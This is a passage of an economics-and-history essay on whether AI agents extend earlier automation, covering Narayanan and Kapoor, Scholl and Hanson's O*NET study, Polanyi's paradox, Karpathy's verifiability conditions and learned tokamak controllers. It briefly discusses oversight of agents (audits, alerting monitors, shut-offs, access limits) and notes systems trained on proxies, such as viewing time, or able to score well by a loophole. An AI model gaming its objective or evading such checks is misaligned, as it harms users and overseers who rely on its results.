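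For this kind of supervision, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic shut-offs, and strict limits on what a system can access. Requiring a person to approve every action would waste most of the benefit of automation and lead the person to approve actions without checking them.

These methods work only if people can judge what the AI has done. Narayanan and Kapoor think they usually can, because they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, since those teams are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, disagrees. He argues that evolution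 never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they are comparing AI with people who use tools, including AI, rather than with unaided people. That makes AI's advantage smaller, but a person who relies on a tool may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

Another weakness of the factory precedent is that, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) observes, AI reaches deep into cognitive and professional work, unlike earlier waves of technology. A loom could take over the weaver's hand movements but not the job of watching the looms. Supervising AI is cognitive work, so AI might take over part of that too.

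### What Narayanan and Kapoor have added and conceded

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore tell readers not to move towards their view when a new model disappoints, or away from it when one impresses. This protects the view from overreaction to news, but it also means that METR's graph can't do much to confirm or refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor call their own central claim "very weak" and say that many readers find it almost tautological.

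Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now concede that it has a real cause. People had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections improved. New AI capabilities reach users at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They also accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale", and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

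Their 2026 work has focused more on agents. According to *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, they published a paper with Stephan Rabanser in February on measuring the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. In April they helped introduce CRUX, a project for evaluating AI on "long, messy tasks". They published the essays *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* in June and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* in August. The word "yet" makes the August claim much easier to defend, because it limits the claim to current agents.

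### Scholl and Hanson's test

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mostly from historical examples, while Keller Scholl, of the Pardee RAND Graduate School, and the economist Robin Hanson looked for a break in the data. Since about 2013, many commentators had claimed that an automation revolution was beginning. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Scholl and Hanson reasoned that such a revolution should change how much automation there is or which kinds of jobs have it.

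Scholl and Hanson used O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations and rates how automated each one is, from "not at all" to "completely". Their study covers 1,505 of these ratings for 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019. They call the ratings expert reports, although O*NET gets most of its ratings by surveying workers in the occupation. The ratings differ widely even between related jobs. Eric Carlson of the Economic Innovation Group points out that in the 2019 data, operators of metal-turning machines were near the top of the range, while custom tailors reported relatively little automation.

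Scholl and Hanson first tested whether pay and employment predicted automation. In simple economic theory, a machine is more worthwhile when it replaces expensive labour and when many workers do the same job, because its design cost is spread more widely. Higher pay and higher employment did predict more automation, as did two measures that other researchers had devised to identify the jobs most vulnerable to future automation. But together these predictors explained only about 15% of the variation in the automation ratings (*R*² ≈ 0.15).

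The researchers then tested 251 job features from O*NET. A model with the best 25 had an *R*² of about 0.55, and adding pay, employment and the vulnerability measures improved it little. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the job, and another was the importance of repeating the same tasks. The loom and the frame plant succeeded under these conditions.

A simplified equation shows what it would mean for the pattern to change:

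$$A_{jt} = a + \sum_k b_k x_{jkt} + c\,t + \sum_k d_k\,t\,x_{jkt} + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

$A_{jt}$ is the automation rating of job *j* in year *t*, and $x_{jkt}$ is the job's score on feature *k*. The coefficient $b_k$ is the starting weight of feature *k*, and $d_k$ measures how that weight changes over time. The constant *c* captures any general rise or fall in ratings over time, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is whatever the features don't explain. If machines had started to take over a new kind of work, such as jobs with little repetition, the weight on repetition should have fallen, making its $d_k$ negative. Scholl and Hanson found no significant change in which features best predicted automation.

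They also found no significant change in average automation. Jobs whose automation increased did not tend to lose pay or employment. Only one of the six relationships they tested was statistically significant, and it linked more automation to more employment.

In *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that job features had become more suitable for automation, by enough that ratings should have risen by about a third of a standard deviation, but the average rating didn't rise significantly. Standards may have drifted, so that an office job that seemed highly automated in 1999 seemed only moderately automated in 2019. Hanson acknowledges that the study can't exclude this, and that automation may have increased greatly if it happened. The stable predictors are therefore better evidence of continuity than the stable average, since a uniform shift in standards would affect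 every job's rating but not the predictors' weights.

### What the data could have detected

The study is a fair test of the claim that a revolution was already well under way in the 2010s, because it would probably have detected a large change in which jobs had automation. It might have missed a small or recent change, because it had only 1,505 ratings for 832 jobs over twenty years, or fewer than two per job. O*NET also updates only about a hundred occupations a year, so a change that began in 2017 would have reached only a fraction of the ratings by 2019.

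The data also end before agents could do long tasks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* treats GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019, as the first usable product of modern AI, and the Niagara transmission line of 1896 as the equivalent for electricity. A factory survey that ended in 1896 would have found few electric motors and would have been a poor guide to the factories of 1930.

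A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose Scholl and Hanson had a 90% chance of finding no change if AI simply continues earlier automation, and a 30% chance if a revolution began in 2013. Their result would then favour continuity by 3 to 1. But if the rival hypothesis is that a break comes after 2022, the chance of finding no change by 2019 would also be 90%, so the ratio would be 1 and the result would favour neither hypothesis.

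The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe makes this problem worse. If a new technology takes decades to affect most jobs, even a revolutionary one would have little visible effect in its first few years. Hanson's best answer is that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends. That would make the lack of early signs informative, but only if those signs should have appeared in job ratings. Language models were improving in research laboratories for some years before they affected many people's work.

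Later evidence for continuity is thin. Hanson added a note in May 2025 to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, another post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that Scholl had told him five more years of data didn't change the results much, but he gave no figures. At O*NET's usual pace, the two annual updates after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have covered about 200 of some 900 occupations. GPT-5, with its two-hour horizon, came out three months after Hanson's note.

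An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined employment since 1999, and projections to 2029, in occupations that writers on automation had cited as examples of jobs at risk. It found little support for a general acceleration of job losses or a break with earlier trends.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a 2025 finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers. The decline was concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. This doesn't establish a general break with earlier automation, but it makes one of Scholl and Hanson's conclusions look premature. They suggested that workers would have little to fear even if a revolution in automation came, because past automation hadn't predicted lower pay or employment, but their data covered only older kinds of automation.

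### Predictions about long tasks

If AI continues earlier automation, agents should take over long work piece by piece. A firm would first give an agent short tasks that are easy to check, then longer ones as it proved reliable. People would still set the goals and handle the exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be constantly tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end. But they also expect firms to hold back, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business.

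The arithmetic of the looms might also apply to AI agents. If an agent works alone for *r* minutes and then needs *m* minutes of a person's attention, one person can supervise *r*/*m* + 1 agents. That is 11 agents if each run lasts an hour and needs six minutes of attention afterward, and 81 if runs lengthen to eight hours and still need only six minutes. Longer tasks would then let one person supervise more agents, as earlier devices let a weaver run more looms.

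But checking an agent's work may take longer when there is more of it, whereas fixing a broken thread takes about as long whether the loom has been running for ten minutes or ten hours. If an eight-hour run needs an hour of checking, one person can supervise only nine agents, fewer than with the hour-long runs. The continuity view therefore fits best if checking remains a substantial part of the work. If checking comes to take very little time, or firms stop doing it, people will have a much smaller role than Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

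They acknowledge that commercial incentives don't always encourage safety. In their account, self-driving car companies with poor safety practices tended to fail, but social media companies neglected safety and prospered, partly because it is hard to trace social harms to a particular product. An agent's mistakes could be easy or hard to trace. A firm will quickly notice if a program an agent wrote crashes, but it may never connect a bad decision to an error in a report the agent wrote months earlier.

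*Grounded Scaling* (2026), which disputes the normal-technology view, proposes a test. On its reading, the normal-technology view predicts that agents' success will improve gradually, with no sharp acceleration when the systems around them improve. The paper predicts an acceleration once agents can verify their results reliably enough, and it accepts that a smooth curve would count against this prediction.

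Smooth progress can still be fast. If an agent's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from one hour to 2,000 hours, about a working year, in eleven doublings, or less than four years. The curve would have no sudden jump, but firms would have little time to adjust. A better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is how quickly firms lengthen the tasks they leave to agents without checking each stage.

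### Confident claims in the past

Supporters of the continuity view answer the objection that old data can't reveal a new break by pointing out that people have predicted such breaks before, with similar confidence. In 2019 the moderator of a Democratic presidential debate told the candidates that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, as saying that people around him had been putting human-level AI two years away since 2017. He treats this as a reason to lean towards the diffusion view, though he adds that forecasting technology is very difficult.

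A history of false alarms is a good reason to discount a forecaster's confidence, but it is much weaker evidence about the systems themselves. A forecast based on measurements of what agents can do deserves more weight than one based on intuition.

Some forecasts of rapid progress have also proved accurate. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting what the world would be like in 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology, but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. His record supports their distinction between capabilities and effects, but it also suggests that the old false alarms are a poor reason to dismiss forecasts of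 how long a task AI will be able to complete.

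## The case that earlier machines say little about AI

There is a good argument that earlier machines, such as the loom, differ too much from AI agents to be a useful guide to them. Most earlier machines did not exercise judgement, because their designers had found ways to make it unnecessary. Such a machine can run for years without providing much evidence about how a system will perform when its work keeps requiring judgement.

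### Tools of the right shape

Katja Grace's *Automated intelligence is not AI* (2020), a short essay for the research group AI Impacts, compares how people and devices do the same tasks, mostly using examples from the kitchen. A person toasting bread over a fire has to keep checking the bread and adjusting its position, while a toaster holds it at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for the right time. People clean an oven by identifying different kinds of dirt and planning how to remove them, but a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a chocolate rabbit takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife, whereas with a mould, the shape of the tin contains all the knowledge of rabbits.

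Grace's explanation is economic. Her argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can apply judgement to almost any problem, so they often start by using it, before anyone has built a tool for the job.
2. If a problem recurs often enough, it becomes worth paying once for a tool that solves only that problem.
3. Until someone can build a machine that works much like a brain, the tool will tend to replace thought with something that is cheap at the time, such as metal.
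4. Past automation often happened under these conditions.

*Conclusion:* a technology can take over mental work without being anything like AI.

Grace does not claim that earlier machines are a poor guide to AI. Her conclusion supports that claim only if we also assume that the success of a tool that avoids judgement is weak evidence about machines that exercise it.

The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a confectioner spends £10 of labour carving each rabbit, casting one costs £1, and a mould costs £450. Each cast rabbit saves £9, so the mould pays for itself after 50 rabbits. In general, the break-even number of uses is

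$$n^* = \frac{F}{c-k}$$

where *F* is the cost of the tool, *c* is the cost of doing the job once by judgement, and *k* is the cost of doing it once with the tool.

The economist Richard Langlois (2002) applies similar reasoning to whole industries in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He argues that mechanisation pays only when production runs are large enough, so machines spread as markets grow. One of his examples is pin-making. In Adam Smith's account, ten men who divided the work made almost 5,000 pins each per day. By Karl Marx's time, one person minding four machines could make nearly 600,000. By 1980, one person with 24 machines could make about 6 million, more than a thousand times the output per person in Smith's account, but the machines still made only pins.

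Readers of Grace's essay *Automated intelligence is not AI* on the forum LessWrong questioned her use of the word "automate". One pointed out that a toaster doesn't automate the judgement involved in toasting bread, because it never decides when to turn the bread or whether it is done. Another suggested that technology usually "obviates" mental work by changing the surroundings. The dispute is mostly about words, but it supports the view that old machines differ in kind from AI.

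A more serious difficulty, raised in a third comment, is that somebody had to think hard to design the rabbit mould, which saves other people from repeating that thought. The judgement therefore moved to an earlier stage of the work, as it did at the Milwaukee frame plant, where development took six years. A long run by such a machine is good evidence of its designers' judgement, but not of any judgement by the machine.

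### Polanyi's paradox

Another reason engineers designed judgement out of tasks is that they often couldn't write it down. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, names this problem after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In conventional programming, a programmer has to understand every step of a task before a computer can carry it out. But people can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, or recognise a species of bird from a glimpse, without being able to state the rules they follow.

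David Autor, an economist at MIT, illustrates the problem with chairs. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back. This excludes chairs without arms or without a back. If the programmer makes those features optional, the definition also covers small tables. A child can easily tell a chair from a small table, but nobody can say exactly how.

Autor also explains why computers mastered some difficult subjects so early. People invented arithmetic and formal logic by writing down rules. Perception, movement and common sense evolved, so programmers had no written rules to copy. By 1960 a computer could solve a system of 60 equations, yet in 2014 Autor still listed organising a closet among the hardest tasks to automate.

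*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) describes two ways around the paradox. The first, which Autor calls environmental control, is to arrange the surroundings so that the machine doesn't need the tacit knowledge. The second is machine learning, in which a program infers the unwritten rules from examples.

Factories use environmental control, arranging the workplace so that machines have less to adapt to. Robots install windscreens in car plants, where the cars arrive in a fixed order and every frame is clean. Firms that replace broken windscreens send technicians, because removing the old glass and preparing the frame require too much adaptation for a robot. Robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, carry whole shelves across a level warehouse floor to human workers. The workers pick out the goods, because robots couldn't do that at a reasonable cost.

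Sometimes the arrangement is so familiar that people overlook it. Cars need smooth, hard surfaces, so Americans have paved an area about the size of Ohio, mostly for roads and car parks. In 2014, Autor compared Google's self-driving car to a train running on invisible tracks, because it relied on detailed maps that people had prepared by hand. It could brake for a pedestrian, but a human driver had to take over at a detour that wasn't on the map.

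The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon had drawn a similar distinction in 1960. Langlois quotes him as writing that we can "adapt organism to environment or environment to organism". Early explorers of the American West crossed rough ground on foot, relying on the human body's ability to adapt. Railway companies laid tracks, which removed almost all the variation a locomotive would have had to handle. Langlois adds that some variation always remains, so factories surround their machines with people who can handle surprises, from maintenance workers to managers.

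Some people now cite Polanyi's paradox as a limit on AI itself, as does a Forbes article summarised by MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences (2026) in *Why AI can’t replicate the experienced executive’s gut instinct*. This stretches Autor's argument, because the paradox limits what programmers can specify, and nobody specifies the behaviour of a learned system. Autor's lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026) use the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing. British Progress' *Is AI the new breadwinner?* makes the objection more carefully, arguing that some tacit knowledge is difficult to capture reliably in training data. That would leave gaps in what a learned system can do, and only tests of particular systems can show how large they are.

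### Longer runs without more ability

A simple model shows how environmental control can lengthen a machine's runs without making the machine any more capable. Suppose that events the designers didn't plan for happen on average *λ* times an hour, and that the machine copes with a fraction *h* of them by itself. It then needs a person *λ*(1 − *h*) times an hour, and its average unattended running time is

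$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda(1-h)}$$

A machine that faces one unplanned event an hour and can't cope with any of them runs for an hour at a time. If engineers standardise its materials and fence off its workspace until such an event happens only once in 1,000 hours, it runs for 1,000 hours at a time, although *h* is still zero. A machine that faces one unplanned event an hour but copes with 99.9% of them would also run for 1,000 hours at a time.

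Running times alone don't distinguish these machines. But if the owner moved both to a site with one unplanned event an hour, the first would stop after about an hour, while the second would keep running for about 1,000 hours, provided it coped with the new events as well as the old ones.

Most of the long runs in earlier automation came from reducing *λ*. The ships that sent out radio beams for the C-54's Atlantic flight reduced it. So did the device that replaced empty bobbins on a loom, by turning a frequent interruption into an event the designers had planned for. Feedback controllers such as the thermostat are a partial exception, because they correct for some events nobody predicted.

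The long record of reliable machines is weak evidence about learned systems. Looms and process controllers didn't need judgement to run for long periods, so engineers would probably have built them whether or not machines could ever exercise it. The record is therefore about equally likely in either case, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The argument also weakens some reasons for doubting AI. Scholl and Hanson found that automation was most common in jobs where equipment sets the pace and repetition is important. Environmental control works well in those conditions, so the finding may describe the limits of that method more than the limits of machines in general. It doesn't show that learned systems will also need repetitive work, just as the thermostat doesn't show that AI agents will soon work alone for years.

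This criticism applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion. That argument depends largely on how firms and regulators behave, and both may well treat a learned system much as they treated earlier technologies.

### Chess programs and onboard planners

Chess programs and Remote Agent, NASA's planning software, are the hardest cases for the view that past automation removed the need for judgement. Both made long series of dependent decisions without having learned to do so from data. IBM's Deep Blue, the best-known chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Daniel Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, quotes Kasparov's description of a machine that evaluated 200 million possible moves a second and won by "brute number-crunching force".

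Such calculation resembles what an AI agent does much more closely than a toaster's operation does, so denying that it is judgement would be a weak defence.

A better reply is that each program worked within one closed set of rules that people could write out. Polanyi's paradox was therefore not an obstacle for either program, and the engineers needed neither of Autor's two methods. Without changing the task, they described it completely enough for a computer to search.

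This reply succeeds against a forecaster who extrapolates from chess to work in general, because a chess program describes only chess.

But if, as the reply implies, a 1990s program could make 40 good decisions in a row once it had an adequate description of its task, then the main obstacle to automating long tasks was producing that description, not making a long chain of decisions. Learned systems can interpret situations that nobody has formally described, so they might manage long tasks sooner than the history of factory machines suggests.

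A chess program always has an exact record of where every piece is, while an AI agent can get its situation wrong and base later decisions on the error. The difference between closed and open tasks is also a matter of degree. Programming languages have exact rules, and a computer can test whether a program works, but the person who asks for the program usually describes it in ordinary language and leaves some requirements unstated. An agent's success at programming is therefore better evidence about open-ended work than a victory at chess, though programming is still partly closed.

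### Restructuring the task

The same history can support an almost opposite conclusion. If machines replaced people for two centuries without having their skills, AI may not need human-like skills to do so either.

Susskind, an economist at Oxford, defends a version of this view. He criticizes a hypothesis that Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed in 2003, that computers replace people in "routine" tasks, which follow explicit rules, and assist them in tasks that require problem-solving or complex communication. Susskind points out that economists who used this distinction kept classing tasks as beyond machines shortly before machines began to do them. In 2003 the example was driving, and an early driverless car with a low level of autonomy appeared two years later. In 2013 the example was taking orders in restaurants, and later that year two American chains announced that they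 were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay.

Autor explains such cases by saying that machine learning can uncover the tacit rules people follow. Susskind thinks this is incomplete, because a machine may follow rules that no person has ever used. He therefore replaces "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if some set of rules would let a machine do it, whether or not those rules resemble a person's method.

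His examples don't all support the same point. The restaurant tablet is a clear case of restructuring, because the customer now enters the order and nobody at the restaurant has to listen to it. Another example is a system that used 129,450 past cases to classify skin discolourations as accurately as dermatologists. There the task stayed the same, and the system learned to do it from examples. This shows that a machine can do skilled work in an unfamiliar way, but not that the work no longer needs skill.

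Restructuring could matter a great deal for long tasks. An insurance claim might take an experienced employee a whole day, mostly because the evidence arrives in letters, photographs and phone calls. If the insurer made claimants upload each document to a labelled field, and software checked each one on arrival, the claim might become twenty short tasks with clear answers. An agent with a time horizon of one hour could then help replace the employee. The agent would be no more capable than before, so a forecast based only on its time horizon would underestimate how much work it could take over.

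The break-even formula suggests that this is likely to happen with tasks that are repeated many times. An insurer that handles 100,000 similar claims a year can afford to redesign the process. Redesign makes much less sense for a task that someone will do only once, such as tracing an unusual fault through a large computer system, and many long projects are like this. Even at the insurer, people would probably still handle the claims that didn't fit the form. One comment on *Automated intelligence is not AI* similarly argues that hard-coded solutions have limits and that flexible understanding is more efficient for a wide enough range of tasks.

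AI could also change the costs in the formula, which could make restructuring more or less worthwhile. If an agent can design a mould or write the software for a new process, *F* falls. If the mould cost £9 instead of £450, the confectioner would break even after one rabbit, and firms could afford to restructure even rare tasks. But if a machine can carve the rabbit well for £2, *c* falls too. With the mould still at £450, the break-even point rises from 50 rabbits to 450, and firms have less reason to restructure.

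In 2002 Langlois expected economics to keep favouring specialised machines, with people doing the work that involves ambiguity and surprise. He drew partly on Simon, who argued that work should be divided by relative advantage. If computers are a thousand times faster than people at bookkeeping but only a hundred times faster at taking dictation, firms should use computers for bookkeeping and people for dictation. This argument holds when computers are scarce enough that using one for dictation means giving up some bookkeeping. If a firm can cheaply run another copy of the software, it can automate both.

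Language models do not fit Langlois's prediction well, because their developers pay for training once and then sell the same model for thousands of different uses. In the past, engineers redesigned tasks to remove the need for judgement because a machine that could supply it was unavailable or too expensive. Where an agent's judgement becomes good and cheap enough, a firm can leave the task as it is.

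## The case that learned systems are a new kind of automation

AI agents may be a new kind of automation if they can supply judgement where earlier machines had to avoid the need for it. Proponents of this view cite four features of learned systems: their programs come from training, one system serves many tasks, users state their goals in ordinary language, and the system can act sensibly in situations nobody planned for. But engineers have built machines that learn, in some sense, since the 1940s, and some of those machines had some of these features.

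### Specification and verification

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, describes the first feature in *Verifiability*. He argues that someone in the 1980s trying to predict which jobs computers would take over should have looked at whether a person could write down the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. For learned systems, he thinks the best predictor is whether an automated process can check the result (verification).

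In speech recognition, for example, nobody can write down complete rules for turning sound into words, but people can count a program's mistakes by comparing its output with a correct transcript.

Karpathy gives three conditions for this kind of practice. The environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. Repairing a program meets all three, because a computer can restore the original files, run thousands of copies and test each repair. Negotiating with a supplier meets none of them well, because the supplier remembers the last attempt, there are few chances to try again, and the two sides may disagree for years about whether the deal was good.

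Efficiency is the hardest condition for long tasks to meet. If training takes 100,000 attempts at an eight-hour task, that is 800,000 hours of work, though 10,000 copies working in parallel could finish it in 80 hours. Parallel copies help less if each result takes five years to appear, because the system can't improve on its first round of attempts until then.

Karpathy says that when a task does not meet these conditions, developers have to rely on weaker methods such as imitation, or hope that skills learned on other tasks will carry over. He uses this to explain why AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming and more slowly at creative and strategic work. One of his examples of a verifiable target, the time people spend watching videos, also shows a limit of the method, because a company can measure viewing time exactly and train a system to increase it whether or not viewers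 benefit.

Karpathy calls AI a new computing paradigm, but he doesn't present learned systems as a break with everything before them. He thinks the best historical comparison is with computing itself. It is harder to show that AI is new when comparing it with older machines that also learned.

### Machine tools that copied a machinist

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to a required shape. Factories use the same tool to make many different parts, often in small batches, so a machine that could make only one part would be of little use to them. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes two ways engineers tried to automate these tools after the Second World War.

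General Electric, the Gisholt company and a few smaller firms developed the record-playback method in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while the equipment recorded the tool's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape made the tool repeat those movements and produce copies. Numerical control needed no demonstration by a machinist. A programmer started from the blueprint, described the part mathematically, worked out the cutting tool's path and translated it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

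In *Forces of Production*, the historian of technology David Noble likens numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose cards somebody had to work out from a drawing. He likens record-playback to the later player pianos, which reproduced a pianist's performance. He argues that the recording captured the machinist's tacit knowledge along with the movements. If so, engineers had a way round Polanyi's paradox in the 1940s, because nobody had to state the rules the machinist followed.

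The tape held only one performance, though, so each new design needed a new demonstration. Conditions could also change between recording and playback. Noble's list includes the material, the temperature, irregularities in the workpiece and wear on the tool. If a cutting tool had worn down by a fifth of a millimetre since the recording, the machine would repeat the old movements and leave too much metal on every part, whereas a machinist would measure the first part and adjust.

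Record-playback repeated one recorded example and could not combine two recordings to make a new part. Language models also learn partly by imitation, but from an enormous number of examples, and they can respond to a request that matches none of them.

Numerical control became the industry standard, which Noble attributes more to power than to technical merit. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959, and numerical control let managers move decisions from the shop floor to the planning office. EBSCO's more cautious encyclopedic account suggests that record-playback's dependence on machinists "may have contributed" to management's dissatisfaction with it. If Noble is right, specification dominated metalworking partly because firms preferred it, so its dominance isn't good evidence that machines could acquire skills no other way. Record-playback survived in robotics,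 where Noble says it was the main method until shortly before he wrote.

### Regulators that tuned themselves

Adaptive controllers adjusted their own settings while they worked. *Regret Analysis* (2025) credits an engineer named Whitaker with the first use of one type, designed to make a machine follow a reference model. It used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduced the error. Control engineers called this the "MIT rule", and developers train neural networks on the same principle today. Early adaptive controllers could be dangerous. In 1967 an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed while using one that tuned its settings by rules of thumb.

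Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed a more systematic method. They considered a process whose parameters are constant but unknown, and combined a way of estimating the parameters with a rule for using the estimates. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, illustrates it with a process that has a single output. In a simplified version, a paper mill measures once a minute how far the weight of its paper is from the set value:

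$$y_{t+1} = p\,y_t + u_t + e_{t+1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the deviation at minute *t*, *p* is the fraction of it that carries over to the next minute, $u_t$ is the controller's correction and $e_{t+1}$ is a random disturbance. An engineer who knew *p* would set $u_t = -p\,y_t$, which cancels the carryover and leaves only the unpredictable disturbance. The regulator doesn't know *p*, so it repeats two steps every minute.

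1. *Estimation.* It finds the value of *p* that best fits the measurements so far, by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

$$\hat p_t = \frac{\sum_{k<t} y_k\,(y_{k+1}-u_k)}{\sum_{k<t} y_k^2}$$

2. *Control.* It applies the correction $u_t = -\hat p_t\,y_t$, as if the estimate were exact.

Suppose the true value of *p* is 0.8 and the paper starts 10 grams per square metre too heavy. The regulator's first estimate is zero, so it makes no correction. A minute later the deviation is 7.5, because 8 grams carried over and a random disturbance took off half a gram. The new estimate is 7.5/10 = 0.75, so the regulator applies a correction of −5.6, and the next deviation is 1. Without the correction it would have been about 6.6, which is 88% of 7.5. The formula combines the two ratios, 0.75 and 0.88, giving more weight to the first because it came from a larger deviation, and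 the estimate becomes 0.80.

Disturbances are often related from one minute to the next, which biases the estimates. *On Self-Tuning Regulators* proves that if the estimates settle, the regulator still ends up with the rule an engineer would have calculated from the true parameters. In a simulation by Åström, the regulator performed very close to the best possible after 50 steps. The simplest version needed no more than 30 lines of code. By 1975 self-tuning regulators had controlled a paper machine and an ore crusher, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year.

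Like a learned system as usually described, a self-tuning regulator has an objective, improves from data and ends up with settings that no engineer chose. But engineers decided in advance what it could learn by choosing the measurements, the form of the equation, the number of parameters and how quickly old data should lose influence on the estimate. The regulator could find a better value of *p* but couldn't detect that it was measuring the wrong thing. Åström writes that the most common mistake was to use a self-tuner for a control design that wouldn't have worked even with known parameters.

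Karpathy's conditions suggest why these machines could learn so little. A paper mill can't rerun the last hour, and every bad correction wastes paper. A regulator that learns during production therefore gets few attempts and can estimate only a few numbers. Other early learning machines faced less risk but had little computing power. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes Cybertron, which Raytheon built in the early 1960s. It had a punched-tape memory and used a rudimentary form of reinforcement learning to analyse sonar signals, electrocardiograms and speech.

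Many researchers see learned systems as continuous with earlier control methods. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) cites a paper called *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*, and the title of *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) makes a similar connection. Nosrati and colleagues describe training language models on human ratings as a control loop in which the ratings are the feedback signal.

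### Learned controllers for fusion plasmas

Learned controllers for physical machinery are an intermediate case between the self-tuning regulator and a language model. Some of the most demanding work is on tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that use magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot gas, for nuclear fusion experiments. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Other teams have since done similar work on several machines.

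Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a learned controller on a machine in China whose plasma tends to drift up or down. Any displacement grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it. Of 251 recent discharges (single runs of the machine), 38% ended in a disruption, and vertical displacement accounted for 77% of the causes the team identified.

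The learned controller took over in more than ten discharges and held the plasma steady for as long as it was in control. In seven that the researchers examined in detail, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. That was comparable to the existing PID controller's error, though the learned controller used the coils less. The team had to add a separate integral term, like the one in a heating controller, to correct for differences between the real machine and the simulation used for training. Xing and colleagues report that PID-type control remains the normal choice on most tokamaks.

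A more ambitious controller, reported in October 2026, has so far been tested only in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a single controller that takes the desired current, density and shape of the plasma as inputs, to avoid retuning for every new experiment. Every millisecond it adjusts nine sets of coil currents and the gas supply. It must also bring the plasma from an early phase, in which the plasma touches the inner wall, to one in which magnetic fields keep it off the wall. Conventional systems handle this transition by switching from one control law to another.

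The researchers tested it on 1,024 combinations of targets. It completed the transition in 86% of cases and kept the plasma clear of the wall until the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. Many failures occurred at high currents, where the targets may be physically impossible.

The controller learned movements that nobody had specified. During the transition it stretched the plasma much faster than its targets called for, which the researchers think made the change smoother and more stable. But they had put a lot of work into designing the objective. The controller could have scored fairly well by leaving the plasma against the wall, so they added a large reward for making the transition. They also gave the most weight to whichever target the controller was furthest from meeting, so that it wouldn't neglect one target to do better on another.

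This controller is much more flexible than a self-tuning regulator. The connections between its two layers of 256 artificial neurons alone have 65,536 adjustable numbers, whereas the regulator in the paper mill had one. It was also trained in a simulator, which meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, as the mill could not. It still works on only one machine, with a fixed set of measurements and outputs. It is less adaptive than the regulator in one respect, because its training ends before the run begins, while the regulator keeps learning for as long as it operates. Neural networks can also play a smaller part. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes a demonstration on MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, in which they replace part of the calculation used to control the plasma's shape.

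### The cost of the next task

The tokamak researchers can request a new plasma by changing some numbers, and a user of a language model can go further, requesting an entirely different kind of work by writing a sentence. This matters because the cost of preparing a machine has always limited which tasks were worth automating.

Suppose a firm has an office task that takes an employee an hour. The costs below are invented, and the agent's cost per run includes a person's time to check the result.

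| Method | Cost to set up | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | None | £40 |
| AI agent | £50 | £8 |
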